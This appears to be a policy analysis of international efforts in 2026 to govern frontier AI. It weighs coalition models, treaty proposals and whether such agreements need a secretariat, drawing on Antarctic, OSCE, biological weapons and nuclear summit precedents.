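In a simple version of his model, *N* identical states each choose an amount of restraint, *q*. Every unit of restraint by any state is worth 1 to all of them, and a state's own restraint costs it *q*²/2. An outsider counts only its own benefit and chooses *q* = 1. The *k* members of a treaty count the benefit to all members, so each chooses *q* = *k*. A member then gets

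*k*²/2 + *N* − *k*,

while an outsider gets

*k*² + *N* − *k* − ½.

If a member leaves a group of *k* states, it becomes an outsider and *k* − 1 members remain. It does at least as well by staying only if (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0, so the largest lasting group has three members, however many states there are. The table shows the payoffs with twenty states, each of which would get 19.5 without a treaty.

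| Members | What each member gets | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 25.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 361.5 |

If all twenty states joined a treaty, each would be about ten times better off than with no treaty, but any one of them would do even better by leaving while the others stayed. Barrett also found that much larger groups can last, as long as the treaty adds little to what members would gain without it. The AI summits seem roughly to fit this pattern, since the number of endorsers grew as the promises weakened.

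The limit of three depends on the model's assumptions that the states are identical, that they leave one at a time, that the remaining members respond only by reducing their own restraint, and that no state pays another to join. If members could also punish a state that left, a penalty of 1.5 would hold a group of four together, but a group of twenty would need 161.5. Barrett later showed that trade restrictions can supply such a penalty, as they did in the Montreal Protocol.

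### Could a few states be enough?

If only two or three states matter, a small group may be all that AI needs. Economists sometimes express shares of a total as a number of equal holders, by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. With the UN panel's shares of computing power, 75 percent for the United States and 15 for China, and the rest spread over many countries, the result is

1/(0.75² + 0.15²) ≈ 1.7.

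Computing power is therefore slightly more concentrated than if two equal states held all of it. In Barrett's model, a group of two states is small enough to last.

These shares are uncertain. Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of 500 AI supercomputers gave about the same percentages, but Epoch estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. Shares by location also don't show who uses the machines, because a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country. The supply of new chips depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, so a group that wanted to control future chips as well as existing ones would need about six members.

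Rivalry is a more serious difficulty. In Barrett's model, states outside the agreement benefit from the members' restraint but do not gain power over them. A state that left an AI agreement might also gain a military or commercial lead. In the example, a member of a two-state group gains only 0.5 by staying, so a lead worth more than that would break up even the smallest group.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down without any agreement. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They follow it through distillation and by adopting methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. If American laboratories held back each new model for six extra months, their Chinese rivals would have about six months'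 less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

If American developers slowed down, how much of their lead they kept would depend on whether Chinese developers slowed down too. As a rough calculation, suppose the compute used for the largest training runs normally grows fourfold a year. A developer that gave up half its compute would then fall six months behind its previous path, which is most of the American lead by ChinaTalk's estimate. The United States would keep a comfortable lead only if Chinese developers depend on American progress. A limit set by one government alone needs no talks, but the next president could remove it, and other countries would have no right to check it.

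### A call from twenty countries

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries as signatories, along with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

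- Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain.
- The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Some reports counted 21 or 22 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and the Commission's president made a twenty-second name.

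The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and review by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

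Crossing a threshold would therefore trigger a meeting, not an automatic halt. The signatories did not say who would decide that a model had crossed it, or what the meeting could order. The Call is not binding, specifies no thresholds and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Governments could start on some of it without a secretariat, since the national testing institutes already compare their methods and any willing government could host a meeting. Verification is the part most likely to need permanent staff.

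The most common criticism is about who did not sign. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as missing. Without the United States and China, the signatories have no direct authority over most of the companies whose models worry them. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, objects to the lack of practical measures. He wants every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, hold companies and their executives liable for serious harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. He would also bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from national markets.

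Supporters can reply that the signatories are preparing standards for others to adopt later. The Call remains open to new endorsements, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wanted to keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries. This argument is reasonable for shared tests and incident reports, because states that start work on them lose little if the United States never joins. It is weaker for burdensome limits, because Barrett's model suggests that an outsider would welcome the others' restraint and stay out unless joining brought a further benefit or staying out put it at a disadvantage.

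### What followed the September call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted an online meeting of governments and companies, and the leaders of nine states signed a joint declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the nine as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had signed the September call, but Britain, France and Japan had not. The French presidency, the Élysée, published the declaration under another title, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

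Nine companies signed too, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch list does not include Google, Meta or any Chinese company. The United States did not sign, but three American companies that build frontier models or supply computing power for them did. American developers could therefore adopt a standard even if their government did not join, though a company can drop a voluntary promise more easily than a state can leave a treaty.

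The Paris text cites the September call and has more detail on what developers and governments should do:

- Developers disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- Governments, researchers and developers create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format, and put testing tools in a shared repository.
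- Governments give whistleblowers a confidential channel, and all sides share warnings of serious incidents.

The Paris signatories were more cautious about institutions than those of the September call. They referred to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Relying on national authorities would leave each government in charge of its own companies. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed that states might oversee models in different ways. It adds that the French communiqué gave no timetable for carrying out the commitments and no sanctions for breaking them.

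Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In a video message reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Paris text. Late signatures may explain the increase. He also argued that companies should have to accept the text's principles to sell in a country's market. This would add the penalty missing from Barrett's basic model, but governments would have to pass laws to impose it, and the Paris text does not oblige them to.

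Guterres called for a multilateral framework on AI risks at the same summit. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that he wanted it to have credible, independent oversight. He was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to take up the proposal.

EU ministers discussed the subject in Brussels on 1 December. Hungary's technology minister said the EU should speak with one voice and initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in frontier laboratories. France and Estonia also supported more international work on AI safety, but these were statements by ministers, not an agreed EU mandate to negotiate.

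None of these meetings opened formal talks on the institution that states were asked to explore in the September call. Governments acted much faster on the call's requests about testing and incident reports than on its request for an institution, as one would expect from the trade-off. Sharing test results requires little of a government, whereas an institution with verification powers would have to enter the laboratories of states that had not agreed to it.

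### Can middle powers go first?

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is the most developed plan for middle powers to take the lead. The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would rest on four guardrails. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to feel confident that AI is a force for good. The British government has not set a threshold for any of these guardrails, so it is unclear what event would trigger a duty.

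The deadline is the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, and it has offered its expertise to other countries. The Institute, a British agency, would in effect do some of the expert work that a secretariat does elsewhere. This would save time, but other governments may wonder whether the first draft favours British interests.

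The main objection to the plan is that it has two possible memberships. The G20 would need the consent of both the United States and China to adopt the compact, but officials also describe a "coalition of the willing" that could go ahead without them. Politico's sources, as relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, said few people knew what form the compact would take. One of them called its success a potential victory for middle powers. The same report expects Britain to avoid any big move in Miami and begin private talks instead, while The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) says Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to outline his ideas there.

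The whole G20 and a coalition would need different texts. A compact for the whole G20 could probably include incident reports and shared testing methods, because Washington and Beijing have already discussed both. A coalition could agree on stricter duties, such as mandatory testing before release, but would have to impose them mostly on foreign companies. If Britain drafts for the whole G20 and turns to a coalition only after the United States refuses, the coalition will start from a text already weakened to win American consent.

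Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed a much stricter plan for middle powers in 2025. The members would agree not to build superintelligence and would check one another, then use trade restrictions and other pressure to bring in the superpowers. They could start with a small coordinating group, but inspections and coordinated sanctions would soon need staff. The plan tries to address Barrett's problem by penalising states that stay out. Its weakness is that many members depend on the superpowers for trade or defence.

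### Treaties that could borrow their staff

The conditional AI safety treaty proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten would give existing national institutes a large role. A model would come under the treaty when its training compute passed a threshold. The developer would then have to accept audits of the model, its security against theft, and the company's risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

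States could use the network of national institutes without first creating an agency, but somebody would have to coordinate it and keep its records. To cover most large training runs, the treaty would need both the United States and China, and China is still outside the network. Governments would also have to give the network authority over foreign developers, which none of them has yet given its own institute, and decide what happens when two institutes interpret the same test result differently.

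José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have examined a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Any state could join the convention without accepting every protocol. They favour a hybrid in which the first text is broad but already includes specific duties where states agree. For AI, the first text might require governments to report serious incidents and leave a cap on training compute to a protocol.

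The time between signing a convention and bringing its protocol into force can vary widely. States signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, and its Montreal Protocol entered into force in January 1989. They signed the UN climate convention in 1992, but its Kyoto Protocol entered into force only in 2005, without the United States. A 13-year delay would make an AI protocol useless because the technology would have changed too much by then.

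The parties to the ozone convention also asked the UN Environment Programme to serve as a temporary secretariat until their first conference could choose a permanent one. An AI convention could borrow staff in the same way, although its parties would have to find an organisation acceptable to both the United States and China. A wide membership would make it harder for either power to claim that the host is aligned with the other. But it would also make it easier for opponents of a protocol to delay its adoption, if the parties chose to adopt protocols by consensus.

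### Agencies from the first day

MIRI proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and open to other states. Its draft treaty would limit training, chips and research from the day it entered into force, and no accident or test result would be needed to trigger the limits. One agency would revise the limits, run the inspections and keep the register of chips. The treaty could not work without the agency's staff, because most of its rules depend on what the agency decides or finds.

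In Barrett's terms, MIRI has chosen the small group whose members matter most, and would then use that group's influence to bring in the others. This makes more sense for AI than for climate change, where emissions come from many countries. However, the plan depends entirely on the two governments that have so far resisted limits the most. MIRI's staff acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, and they expect advances in AI to make the agreement less effective if governments wait.

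Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organisation is meant to promote joint innovation, wider access to AI and coordination of rules, and the Chinese government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. The proposal would not limit the size of the models members may train or impose any duty in response to a dangerous event, so members would gain access to cooperation without having to give up much.

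This probably helps explain why the organisation already has 29 signatories, while none of the proposals for strict limits has been signed. The United States is unlikely to join a body that China has designed and may host. If the organisation later wrote safety standards, they could differ from those used by countries in the Western testing network. Developers working in both groups of countries would then have to satisfy both sets of standards, and states would have trouble comparing the results.

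### Can companies set the pace?

Laboratories could also slow down before governments agree on anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He wants outside evaluators in each laboratory first, then coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and then cooperation among governments. The Straits Times reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for slower development, while The Brussels Times reported that the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed.

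On 30 November Amodei turned to national law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the duties he would place on developers of frontier models:

- They would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally.
- They would submit it to independent tests, and the government could block it if it was unsafe.
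- They would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
- They might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- They would have to meet set safety thresholds before going further.

The waiting period is the clearest limit on pace. Suppose a company normally takes 120 days to build each model with the help of the previous one. If all work on the next model had to wait 90 days, each round would take 210 days and progress would fall to 57 percent of its former rate. With a 60-day wait, it would fall to 67 percent. In practice, much of the work could continue with older models, so the slowdown would be smaller.

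National regulators and evaluators could run this scheme without an international secretariat. At first, it would include only the companies that a country could regulate and any others that volunteered. Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. But companies face Barrett's problem as well as states, because a laboratory that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't. Laboratories that agree to slow down together may also break competition law.

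Critics also think the measures are too weak. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet judge whether a six-week delay makes much difference.

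Less binding industry promises are easier to obtain. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended King Charles III's launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI. The National reports that, under the principles, developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but that the drafters did not design the principles to shape regulation.

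### Who would call the first meeting?

Most of these plans say more about an institution or a set of duties than about the negotiations that would produce it. The table sorts the plans by when they would need a secretariat.

| Plan | Secretariat | What it offers the negotiators | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's steps | Never, for national rules | Steps that one company or country can take alone | How rival governments would agree on a pace |
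| Manchester Compact | Never, if it stays within the G20 | A chair, draft standards and a deadline | Whether the United States and China must consent |
| Call for Control | Later | A list of tasks for an institution | Venue, chair, mandate and decision rule |
| Conditional treaty | Later, if institutes can't coordinate the audits | Existing institutes to do the technical work | How China and the existing network would come together |
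| Framework convention | Later, with borrowed staff at first | An order of work, from general duties to protocols | Who would convene the first conference |
| Middle powers' ban on superintelligence | Later, but probably soon | A way to begin without the leading states | Who would decide when to increase the pressure |
| MIRI's treaty | From the first day | A full draft to argue over | How to get Washington and Beijing to begin |
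| World AI Cooperation Organization | From the first day | A host and a signed founding agreement | Whether it would ever negotiate limits |

The Manchester Compact is the easiest of these to turn into talks, since Britain will have the chair and has set a date. Britain could also pursue a stricter plan that year. It might ask one working group to draft a text on incident reports for the whole G20, and separately invite the states that signed the September call to draft a testing duty. The two texts could move forward independently, so an American refusal of the second would not block the first.

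A group that hopes the United States and China will join later also has to decide what they could change when they do. If they can change nothing, the two governments will see the agreement as rules that others wrote for them, the kind of agreement Trump has rejected most firmly. But if either can reopen the whole text, the founding members will have made their concessions for nothing. The founders could let a large new member request a review of the technical standards within six months of joining, but exclude the duties to test models and report incidents from that review.

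## What goes wrong after signature, and when do states add a secretariat?

A right to request a review has little effect unless some government receives the request, circulates it and calls the meeting. During negotiations, a chair who wants a result does this work. After signature, the diplomats move to other posts, but someone still has to do the work for as long as the agreement lasts.

| Task | What a rotating host can do | What tends to lapse |
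|---|---|---|
| Collecting declarations | Ask for them once a year and pass them on | Reminders to late states, and comparison with earlier years |
| Settling disputes | Provide a room and a chair | Fact-finding that both sides accept |
| Updating technical annexes | Put proposals on the agenda | Preparation between meetings |
| Admitting members | Circulate the application | Little, although members may block it for political reasons |
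| Calling urgent meetings | Act quickly, if it wants to | The meeting itself, if the host is involved in the dispute or nobody has agreed on a procedure |

Rotating hosts are best at tasks with a fixed date. Other tasks can go unfinished, as one did under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Article VII promises help to a state endangered by a violation, but Arms Control Law's *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’* points out that the parties never settled how to trigger that help or who should take part.

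Permanent staff don't solve every problem in the table. In 2022 Russia used the BWC's consultation clause to accuse the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. The parties met in Geneva with support from UN staff but could not agree on a finding.

### Antarctica, 1961–2004

The Antarctic Treaty parties went without a secretariat for longer than most treaty parties. *The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty at 20* (Arpi, 2026) describes how the states with a vote took turns hosting meetings, in English alphabetical order. Each host prepared and translated the documents, so the quality of the records depended on the host's resources. Information arrived late, and no central office kept the files.

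Britain and others suggested a permanent secretariat for the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and South Africa proposed a small one in 1961. Argentina, Australia and Chile, which claimed territory in Antarctica, were among those reluctant in 1959. Governments feared that a body with its own legal standing might weaken such claims.

Pressure grew in the 1980s as China, India and Brazil joined, the parties argued over mining, and developing countries led by Malaysia challenged the treaty's legitimacy at the UN. In their 1985 report, the parties first acknowledged the need for a permanent office. An environmental protocol in 1991 gave them many more legal duties, and a year later they agreed to create a secretariat.

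The Antarctic Treaty parties took another twelve years to open the secretariat, mostly because they disagreed about where to put it. Argentina, which had spoken against a permanent body as recently as 1991, offered Buenos Aires in 1992. Britain, whose Antarctic claim overlaps with Argentina's, opposed that location until 2001. The office opened in September 2004, before all the parties had legally approved it, and at first relied on voluntary payments.

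The Antarctic Treaty Secretariat now has ten staff. The voting states pay half its costs in equal shares and half according to their Antarctic activities and means. The staff organise meetings, translate papers and maintain an archive, but may not interpret the treaty or assess whether a state is complying. An Australian official told parliament that the provisional office had significantly improved the flow of information within five months, according to the Joint Standing Committee on Treaties' *Establishment of the Antarctic Treaty Secretariat*. The secretariat has not made consensus easier, and in recent years the parties have failed to agree on voting status for Canada and Belarus, or on special protection for emperor penguins.

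### Europe after 1990

After the European security conference of 1972–75, its participants held long follow-up meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna without permanent staff. In November 1990 the leaders of 34 states signed the Charter of Paris, which created a small secretariat in Prague, a Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna and an Office for Free Elections in Warsaw.

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe added a secretariat as the Cold War was ending, because governments that had used the conference to criticise each other now wanted continuous work from it, such as observing elections and exchanging military information. Growth in membership can't explain the decision, since the conference still had almost the same members as in 1975. Membership grew afterwards, and by the end of 1992 the conference had more than fifty members and a war in the former Yugoslavia to deal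 with. It gained a secretary general and, in 1995, a new name, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

### Four officials for biological weapons

The BWC's text makes no provision for institutional support (UN Geneva, *New unit created to combat biological weapons*, 2007). After the United States rejected the verification protocol in 2001, an inspectorate was no longer feasible. In December 2006 the parties settled for a three-person Implementation Support Unit within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. They agreed in 2022 to add a fourth post.

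The parties pay for the unit. The whole convention's annual budget is just over $2.1 million, according to *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide with figures from about 2024. That averages about $11,000 per party, yet many governments have paid late or not at all. In March 2017 the Russian, British and American ambassadors jointly warned that the available money would cover staff contracts only until the end of April, according to Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017). Enough money then arrived to extend the contracts to the end of the year.

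The unit's main routine task is to collect the yearly declarations on laboratories, disease outbreaks and similar matters that the parties have exchanged since 1987. In 2007, the year the unit opened, a record 61 states sent one, but that was only 38 percent of the parties, and just 17 met the deadline, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Report of the Implementation Support Unit* (2007). By September 2025 the record had risen to 113, or about 60 percent, according to the unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

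The unit probably deserves some of the credit, since it sends reminders and runs the online filing system. The European Union has also given over 14 million euros since 2006, mostly to build capacity in developing countries, according to UNODA's *European Union support to the Biological Weapons Convention*. But about two-fifths of the parties still don't declare anything, and the unit has no mandate to check whether the declarations are true.

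A small dispute in August 2026 showed the value of good records. The English text of a 2011 decision asked states to report "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates checked the versions in the UN's other official languages, which all meant every two years. A 2018 document from the unit showed that states had followed that meaning in practice. Under a rotating host, the host government would have had to find these papers in its predecessors' files, if it had those files.

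### The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–16

President Obama invited 46 other governments to Washington in 2010 to discuss keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Three more summits followed, in Seoul, The Hague and Washington again. The summits had no secretariat. Senior aides to the leaders, called sherpas, prepared each meeting and negotiated a joint communiqué by consensus.

Much of the practical progress came from voluntary pledges. A country could make its own pledge, called a "house gift", or a joint pledge with others, called a "gift basket", without waiting for the whole group to agree. Leaders wanted something to announce, so each summit served as a deadline. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium and shipped out the last of it in March 2012, just before the Seoul summit.

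The Nuclear Security Summits ended in 2016, near the end of Obama's presidency, as their organisers had planned. Russia had already stayed away from the last one. Without the summits, participants lost their leaders' attention and a regular deadline. They left action plans for five existing bodies, including the IAEA and Interpol, and about forty governments formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group, in which officials still meet. Some pledges made by groups of states also became IAEA documents that other states can join, including a 2014 promise by 35 countries to follow the agency's security guidance.

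The AI summits could fairly easily copy the gift baskets: a few governments might promise to test models before release, or to register new chips, and report on it at the next summit. But when the summits ended, there would be no agency to take over the work, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA.

### What came before the staff

More parties, more data and more disputes preceded the Antarctic secretariat, but the other cases fit this pattern less well.

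| Group | What had grown | What made staff acceptable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Parties, environmental duties and outside criticism | A purely administrative role, and Britain's consent to Buenos Aires | Secretariat after 43 years |
| European conference | Tasks that continued between meetings | The end of the Cold War | Three offices after 15 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Parties, and a backlog of missing declarations | The failure of a stronger plan, and a very small unit | Three staff after 32 years |
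| Nuclear Security Summits | Pledges to follow up | Nothing, since other bodies could take the work | No secretariat |

States seem to want staff when the workload grows, but they add staff only when no important government still feels threatened by the idea. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the nuclear exporters' group still manages without staff.

### Would AI shorten the timetable?

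The workload would grow much faster under an AI agreement. If thirty states updated a chip register every quarter, roughly as often as MIRI's draft treaty requires, they would send 120 declarations in the first year. That is more than the BWC has received in any year in almost four decades. Each chip declaration might list thousands of chips.

Thresholds would also need frequent revision. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, and the parties can tolerate a cap that has slipped by a factor *F*, they must revise it every

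*h* × log₂*F* months.

Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of eight months. At that rate, parties who could tolerate a slip by a factor of 2 would have eight months between revisions, and parties who could tolerate only a factor of 1.5 would have less than five months. The table shows how far a cap would slip at that rate and at the faster one considered earlier.

| Time between revisions | Slip if compute needs halve every 8 months | Slip if efficiency grows sixfold a year |
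|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 6 times |
| 5 years | about 180 times | about 7,800 times |

The BWC holds its main review conference about every five years. Its working group must finish at a session due on 7–11 December 2026 for its proposals to reach the 2027 conference. In August the group's chair warned that it might have to find ways for that conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, because they could otherwise wait until 2032. An AI agreement on the same schedule would be too slow to limit compute effectively.

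Speed alone wouldn't make governments accept staff sooner, though. The Antarctic parties knew what work they needed done but still argued for years about where to put the secretariat. The BWC's unit was fully operational less than eight months after the decision to create it, largely because it didn't need a new headquarters and moved into two rooms of an existing UN office. For AI, finding a host that both Washington and Beijing would accept could take longer than hiring the staff.

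### Devices short of a secretariat

States that can't agree on a secretariat could still form a pool of seconded staff, officials whom governments lend to the group and keep paying. The OSCE fills many of its field posts this way. A pool of six on two-year terms, with three replaced each year, would always include people who remembered the previous round. Seconded officials depend on their own governments for promotion, so they could keep a register but shouldn't rule on a rival's compliance. If the pool included officials from rival states, they could at least watch how each other handled the files.

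Parties could also put the numbers in a technical annex and let a smaller committee amend it. The Montreal Protocol, which has a secretariat, is a model for the legal part. If consensus fails, its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds everyone after six months without new ratifications. An AI committee might include the United States, China and five elected states. The committee's power would need a limit, or parliaments might refuse to accept it. If it could cut the cap by up to half every eight months, it could just keep pace with the central estimate of algorithmic progress.

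The BWC's parties are considering a more cautious version, in which scientific experts advise but don't decide. Some delegations wanted the experts to report every year, while others wanted reports only to the conference held every five years. In August they agreed on annual reports plus a compilation every five years. They had not settled how far their annual meeting could act on the advice.

A fixed review date brings the parties together even if no government wants to request a meeting. Reviews of a compute threshold could take place every six months, with the host and the deadline for proposals already named. Negotiators can also make a rule expire automatically unless the parties renew it. The mandate of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit works this way, and the parties have renewed it three times, most recently in 2022.

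Expiry dates are dangerous when renewal requires consensus. In March 2022 Russia refused to extend the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine, and the mission had to close. If a whole AI treaty expired unless every party agreed to renew it, any party could end it the same way. It would be safer if only the figure in the annex expired and a stricter one replaced it by default, as with a cap that falls on a schedule.

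### The case against more staff

Cost is a weak objection to a small secretariat. The main event of the 2027 AI summit alone will probably cost well over twice the yearly budget of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). But judging whether a training record is genuine takes experts, who are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than international bodies usually do. Even a cheap office is vulnerable if governments don't pay, as the BWC's was in 2017.

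Capture is a more serious risk. The host country might influence the staff, and specialists hired from a few laboratories might share those laboratories' views. Governments take this risk seriously even when the staff only organise meetings, as Britain showed by long resisting Buenos Aires as the seat of the Antarctic Treaty secretariat. But a rotating host also has interests, and usually more freedom to pursue them. The Antarctic parties reduced the risk by making the secretariat subordinate to their own meeting, approving its budget each year and choosing its head themselves.

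The same controls can make an office slow. OSCE members decide on money and senior appointments by consensus, and in September 2024 the organization's four top posts fell vacant and stayed empty until December because members couldn't agree on who should hold them. More formal bodies also mean more meetings. At the BWC talks in August, some delegations had only one person available and couldn't follow all the groups meeting at the same time.

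Supporters of a secretariat can answer that most of this delay comes from the decision rule, which would also slow a rotating host. An AI agreement could avoid some of the delay by setting the budget for several years at a time and letting a deputy act when a post is vacant. Staff could then send incident warnings and chase missing declarations without asking permission each time, while governments would still decide on thresholds and penalties.
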